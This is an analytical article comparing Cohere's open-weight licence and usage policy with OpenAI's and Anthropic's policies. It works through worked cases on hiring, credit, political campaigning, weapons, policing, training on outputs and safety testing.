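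The licence is a standard Creative Commons text with an addendum, through which Cohere makes compliance with the Cohere Labs policy a condition of using the weights. Cohere Labs requires users to obey the law and prohibits six kinds of use:

1. **Violence and harm:** promoting violence, threats, hate speech, self-harm or sexual exploitation, or targeting people over protected characteristics.
2. **Harassment and abuse** of individuals or groups.
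3. **Sexual exploitation, harm or abuse,** particularly of children.
4. **Sensitive information:** collecting, disclosing or inferring private details, such as someone's health, without lawful authority or the necessary consents.
5. **Fraud and deception:** passing off generated content as human, and creating false identities to deceive or harm people, for instance through spam, fake reviews or deepfakes.
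6. **Synthetic data for commercial uses:** generating data for commercial purposes, including to train or benchmark a product.

The list is shorter than the one for API customers, although it has a separate rule on harassment. It doesn't mention weapons, malware or automated decisions about people. A housing charity could let a downloaded Command R model choose its tenants without breaking any of the six rules, if it obeyed the law and didn't target people over protected characteristics. Doing this through the API would violate the Usage Policy.

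The ban on commercial synthetic data closes a possible gap in the licence, whose Creative Commons text covers copying, sharing and adapting the weights. A company might generate thousands of customer-service conversations with Command R, train its own chatbot on them, and argue that the conversations are not a copy or adaptation of the weights. The sixth rule directly prohibits generating data for this purpose. A university can still generate data for a non-commercial research model.

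### Why Cohere can't switch off a downloaded model

Each API request goes to Cohere's servers with the customer's key. If Cohere revokes the key, its servers stop answering requests that use it. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need a key, because the model runs on their own computer, with or without an internet connection. Cohere could take the files off Hugging Face, but existing copies would still work, and under the licence, people who follow the rules would keep their rights.

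Cohere's remaining remedy is legal. A user who breaks the licence, including the Cohere Labs policy, automatically loses the right to use the weights. The right returns automatically if the user fixes the violation within 30 days of discovering it, but Cohere can still seek a remedy for the violation. For example, a group that used Command R to write fake reviews and deleted them two weeks after realising this broke the rules could use the model again, but Cohere could still sue over the reviews.

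Cohere would first have to identify the group and show which model wrote the reviews, which is difficult when the text has no reliable trace of its origin. It would then sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. The licence allows for both claims, which could matter if a court decided that copyright didn't protect the weights. A lawsuit is unlikely to stop an anonymous spammer, though it might work against an established company.

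### Command A+ and the Apache licence

Cohere gave up even this remedy with its newest Command weights. On 20 May 2026 it released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution and has no list of prohibited uses. VentureBeat, citing Gomez, reported that this was the company's first Apache 2.0 release. That seems to be true only of the Command family, since Cohere's representative on Hugging Face had already described an earlier model, Aya, as an Apache release.

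The rules for Command A+ therefore depend on how someone gets it. Cohere applies the Usage Policy to its own deployments through its commercial agreements, and lists only the Apache licence for the open-source version. The model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* (2026), also gives Apache 2.0 as the licence and doesn't mention the Cohere Labs policy. Cohere states in the Usage Policy that the policy covers all its products, "including Cohere models", but a downloader who has signed no other agreement has a strong argument that it doesn't bind them.

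A retailer that uses Command A+ through Cohere's hosting to reject job applicants with no human review breaks the Usage Policy and its contract. If it downloads the same model for this purpose, it still has to obey employment, privacy and AI law, but it breaks no Cohere rule. It could also train a competing model on the downloaded model's outputs.

The main practical barrier is hardware. For the most compressed version, Cohere Labs recommends at least one Nvidia B200 chip or two H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. The cost would deter some individuals but not a company or a well-funded spammer. Hugging Face showed 86,408 downloads of that version in one month, although one user can download a model many times.

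There is a reasonable case for giving up this control. Cohere (2026) presents the release as a step towards "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation controls itself. A government that runs Command A+ on its own machines doesn't have to worry that Cohere will suspend its access, which the API agreement lets Cohere do for any reason. But untrustworthy users who download the model get the same assurance.

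Cohere also can't guarantee that a downloaded model keeps its safeguards. It says Command A+'s protections against core harms can't be adjusted, which is reasonable for the hosted model. But someone with the weights can retrain the model to weaken its refusals, and the Apache licence allows them to modify it.

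## The same uses under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

A business that finds Cohere's rules too strict or too vague can often switch to a model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies have revised their rules since Cohere's text, which dates from 21 November 2024. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November.

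The three companies' rules had more in common in April 2024, when Klyman compared them. All three had detailed lists of restrictions and explicitly banned political campaigning or lobbying. The clearest difference was that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned weapons and Cohere didn't. Klyman also named OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Cohere, among the developers that restricted surveillance. The comparison used Cohere's old Usage Guidelines, and Cohere added restrictions on both that November. Cohere and OpenAI tied in Klyman's count of prohibited uses, but the count covers only explicit mentions, so it measures how detailed a policy was, not how strict.

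The table compares the policies now in force.

| Use | Cohere | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions on jobs or credit | Bans them without mentioning human review | Bans them without human review | Allows them if a qualified person reviews them and the individual knows about the AI |
| Honest political campaigning | Probably allows it | Bans it at scale | Allows it |
| Weapons | Bans production, sale and marketing; doesn't name chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Bans development, procurement and use; names all three | Bans development and illegal sales; names all three |
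| Consensual sexual content involving adults | No general ban | No general ban | Bans it |
| Law enforcement and national security | Bans predictive policing and illegal surveillance | Requires approval | Bans criminal justice decisions and most surveillance; may adapt its rules for governments |
| Training another model on outputs | No rule in the policy, but its contracts restrict this | Bans it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Requires authorisation |
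| Safety testing without permission | Bans bypassing safeguards | Bans all unsolicited testing | Bans bypassing safeguards |

### Decisions about jobs and credit

Cohere bans "automated determinations about individuals" in areas such as employment and financial products. OpenAI bans automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Anthropic lets customers use Claude to recommend a decision, but someone with the training or experience to judge the output must meaningfully review the recommendation and be free to change it. The customer must also tell the affected individual that it used AI.

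The three companies' policies often lead to the same result. A retailer whose software rejects job applicants with no human involved breaks all three companies' rules. A bank should satisfy all three if a trained loan officer examines every application, can overrule the model, and tells applicants about the AI. Cohere doesn't promise that human review makes a use acceptable, but a decision that the officer really makes is hard to call automated. If the bank didn't tell applicants about the AI, it would break only Anthropic's rule, although the law might also require disclosure.

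The recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications has a harder case. Anthropic lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as high-risk, so the ranking itself needs meaningful review, and checking only the top 20 would probably not be enough. OpenAI's rule extends to "other steps that materially affect" a person's interests, which suggests that the 380 unread applications also need human review. Cohere may well reach the same result, but its customers have less written guidance.

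For the tool that summarises CVs, both Cohere and Anthropic exempt internal summaries. Anthropic's exemption ends where the summary becomes the recommendation itself, so a summary that closes with "not recommended for interview" would need a review. Cohere leaves open whether its exemption covers such a summary.

OpenAI also bans evaluating or classifying people by their "personal traits", and makes no exception for human review. A hiring tool that scores applicants' personalities could break this rule even if a recruiter checked every score.

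Anthropic is the most lenient of the three in some cases. A lender could let Claude reject every applicant below a set income, because Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. An insurer could also let Claude pay claims in full without review, because Anthropic exempts certain favourable decisions about insurance, healthcare and public benefits, though not about loans or job offers. Cohere and OpenAI don't distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions, so paying a claim automatically could break their rules.

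Anthropic once took an approach close to Cohere's. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about employment, housing and creditworthiness outright. In June 2024, Anthropic replaced that ban with requirements for professional review and disclosure. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs. The current text has no such limit, so it clearly covers an employer that ranks applicants internally. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that, according to Anthropic, the requirements themselves haven't changed.

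### Political campaigning

Cohere probably allows a candidate to produce 50,000 copies of an accurate leaflet about tax plans, despite the policy heading that suggests otherwise, but OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. OpenAI also bans lobbying, which Cohere mentions only in its heading.

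Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on political uses. In June 2024 it still banned promoting any candidate, party or position. It narrowed that ban in September 2025 because users said it limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic has also dropped its ban on targeting voters based on individual profiles, which applied until November 2026.

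The candidate can therefore use Claude to write the leaflet and adapt it for different voters. Anthropic still bans fabricated endorsements, hidden sponsorship and mass automated calls that conceal their artificial origin. It also bans tracking people's online activities without their consent, so a campaign that tailored leaflets to secretly collected browsing histories could break the rules.

### Weapons and controlled substances

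A nerve agent is a weapon, so Cohere's general ban covers its production even though Cohere doesn't name chemical weapons. The ban applies less clearly to research done before any weapon exists. A user who asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people could say that they aren't producing a weapon. Anthropic specifically bans modifying biological agents to change their transmissibility, lethality or resistance to medical countermeasures. OpenAI names biological weapons but not this type of research. Cohere could rely on its High Risk rule, since the work could foreseeably cause deaths, but it would have to argue that the rule applies.

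Cohere's rule is stricter for lawful businesses. Anthropic bans only illegal weapons sales, so a licensed gun shop could use Claude to write its catalogue. OpenAI bans weapons "procurement", which might include helping a customer choose and buy a gun. Both companies limit their drug rules to illegal or illicit dealings, so a licensed pharmacy could use either company's models to manage its morphine stock. Cohere's wording leaves it unclear whether the pharmacy could use its models for this.

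### Sexual content involving adults

Anthropic bans erotic chats and depictions of "sexual intercourse or sex acts", with no exception for fiction. A romance publisher couldn't use Claude to write an explicit scene between consenting adults. Cohere and OpenAI have no such general ban. OpenAI bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, while Cohere bans sexually exploitative or abusive uses.

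A model might still refuse the publisher's request. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, in which the company described reducing "inappropriate erotic content" in its training data because such content violated its usage policies. A model can retain the effects of an old rule after the company changes its policy.

### Police and national security

The three companies' rules can produce three different results for the same police force. It might want a model to suggest which of 200 burglary reports to investigate first, with a detective making the final choice:

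- **Cohere** would probably allow this, because the detective makes the decision and the model assesses reports, not the risk that a particular person will offend.
- **OpenAI** would have to approve it first. It bans law enforcement, intelligence and national security uses without its "review and approval".
- **Anthropic** bans it. Its rule covers making or suggesting decisions to investigate, so the detective's review doesn't help.

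Anthropic bans battlefield management and software for targeting weapons. Cohere has no separate rule on military uses, though its ban on producing weapons would cover some of them.

The public policies don't fully show what OpenAI and Anthropic allow, because both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may approve particular partners, but it still requires human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and keeps its limits on mass domestic surveillance. It says these national security principles already existed before it added them to the policy. Klyman warned in 2024 that such private contracts can mislead regulators and the public about how customers use a model. Cohere's policy mentions exceptions only for research, although the company could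 presumably negotiate others.

### Training another model

Cohere addresses the use of outputs to train other models in its contracts, while OpenAI and Anthropic address it in their policies. OpenAI bans using its outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban includes indirect help, such as scoring another model's answers or designing its training tasks, and it applies even if someone else trains the model. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to use its outputs to train any AI model.

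A retailer that trains a help-desk model on 50,000 collected answers would need Anthropic's authorisation. It would probably also break OpenAI's rule if the new model was meant to replace OpenAI's at the help desk. OpenAI might allow a small filter that only recognises spam, because it hardly substitutes for a general language model, but Anthropic's wording has no exception for small or specialised models.

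OpenAI justifies its rule on safety grounds, arguing that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, but commercial motives probably also matter. Klyman found that developers use such restrictions to stop others from building competing products. He noted that OpenAI had reportedly suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, under similar business terms.

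### Testing without permission

The university team that wants to test whether a model will write phishing emails should ask all three companies first, though their bans differ in scope. The team might send 500 harmful requests and count the refusals, without trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI would object, because it bans any "unsolicited safety testing". Cohere and Anthropic ban bypassing restrictions, so the team could argue that plain requests don't qualify. That argument is weaker under Anthropic's policy, which counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a form of bypassing.

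The contracts can reverse this result. Cohere's API agreement prohibits benchmarking, but OpenAI's policy allows it within its limits on training. A team comparing how accurately the models summarise legal documents would therefore have more freedom under OpenAI's policy.

Researchers have objected to such restrictions for years. Klyman cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking for protection. Security specialists can now apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but they still need the company's permission.

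### Learning of a violation and suspecting one

Cohere says it can act if it "learns" that a customer has violated the policy. Anthropic also used "learns" until November 2026. It can now act if it suspects that a customer "may have violated" the policy, and its possible responses now include warnings and limits. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it "reasonably believe[s]" this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

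Cohere's policy offers little more protection than OpenAI's or Anthropic's to a legal publisher whose prompts about murder trials trigger an alarm. Under the policy, Cohere would have to learn of an actual violation before acting, but its API agreement lets it suspend access for any reason. The policy's wording matters more to customers whose contracts, like the Azure licence, limit suspension.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe in general terms how they look for violations. Anthropic has a team that runs detection and monitoring. It tells customers that a blocked output isn't by itself evidence of a violation, which would help the publisher. OpenAI says it monitors use with privacy safeguards and invites customers to appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Cohere's policy doesn't mention monitoring or appeals.

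These descriptions don't show that either company enforces its rules better than Cohere. Klyman reported in 2024 that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. The current policies describe more of the process, but customers still can't tell from them how often the companies suspend accounts or reverse their decisions.

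### Tracing earlier versions

OpenAI publishes a changelog with 14 entries, the oldest from February 2021. It shows, for example, that in November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began to rely on monitoring. Cohere also loosened its approval process, but its undated pages don't show when.

The changelog is only a rough guide. OpenAI says that in October 2026 it "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses, but it appears to have extended them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) referred to high-stakes "decisions", while the new text refers to "actions", including transactions and submissions. For example, an AI agent that files a family's visa application makes a submission without making a decision. OpenAI links to the previous version, so customers can compare the two.

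Anthropic keeps its old policies online in full. Rijo lists five versions, which took effect in September 2023, June 2024 (on two dates), September 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic published posts explaining the last two revisions. It gave customers 35 days' notice of the latest revision, and OpenAI gave 30.

Cohere's page has one date, no summary of changes and no link to the Usage Guidelines. A customer that wants to know whether Cohere still bans automated social media posts has to find an old copy and compare it with the current page.

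### What a shorter policy gains and loses

Anthropic's policy is 17 pages long as a PDF, according to Rijo. Cohere's is far shorter, and OpenAI's is closer to Cohere's in length. Short, general rules can cover new forms of misuse without being revised. For example, a mattress company might set up 30 supposedly independent review sites so that chatbots recommend its products. Anthropic now specifically prohibits this, but Cohere's 2024 ban on fake reviews and misleading content already covers most of it.

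Anthropic's experience partly supports the general approach. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic's policy already banned this, but the relevant rules were scattered across several sections. The company combined them because it thought customers needed a clearer rule.

The disadvantage is clearer for a warehouse that uses a language model to steer a forklift. Under Anthropic's new rules, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, it must go into a safe state if the connection fails, and a separate controller must enforce limits such as speed. Cohere bans any use whose failure could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury, and the warehouse can't tell from the policy whether an emergency stop would reduce the danger enough to make the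 forklift acceptable.

General wording also has limits. Anthropic now bans "sustained and needless" abuse of its models, which no clause in Cohere's policy would obviously cover. Cornelißen considers the ban the least important change for companies building products, but points out that a customer or a legal department can hold a company to a rule once it is explicit.

General wording benefits Cohere less than it might seem, because Cohere can change its policy at any time. It could add a specific rule about forklifts instead of relying on a vague one to cover them in advance. Meanwhile, the vague wording leaves its customers unsure what the policy allows.

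Cohere's focus on business customers may explain some of the gaps. OpenAI has detailed rules about teenagers, such as bans on promoting unhealthy dieting to minors and on underage sexual roleplay. Cohere may have seen less need for such rules because they matter more for a consumer chatbot than for an insurer's document search, but it hasn't explained its choices. Its business focus doesn't explain why its rules suit licensed pharmacies, which are also businesses, worse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do.
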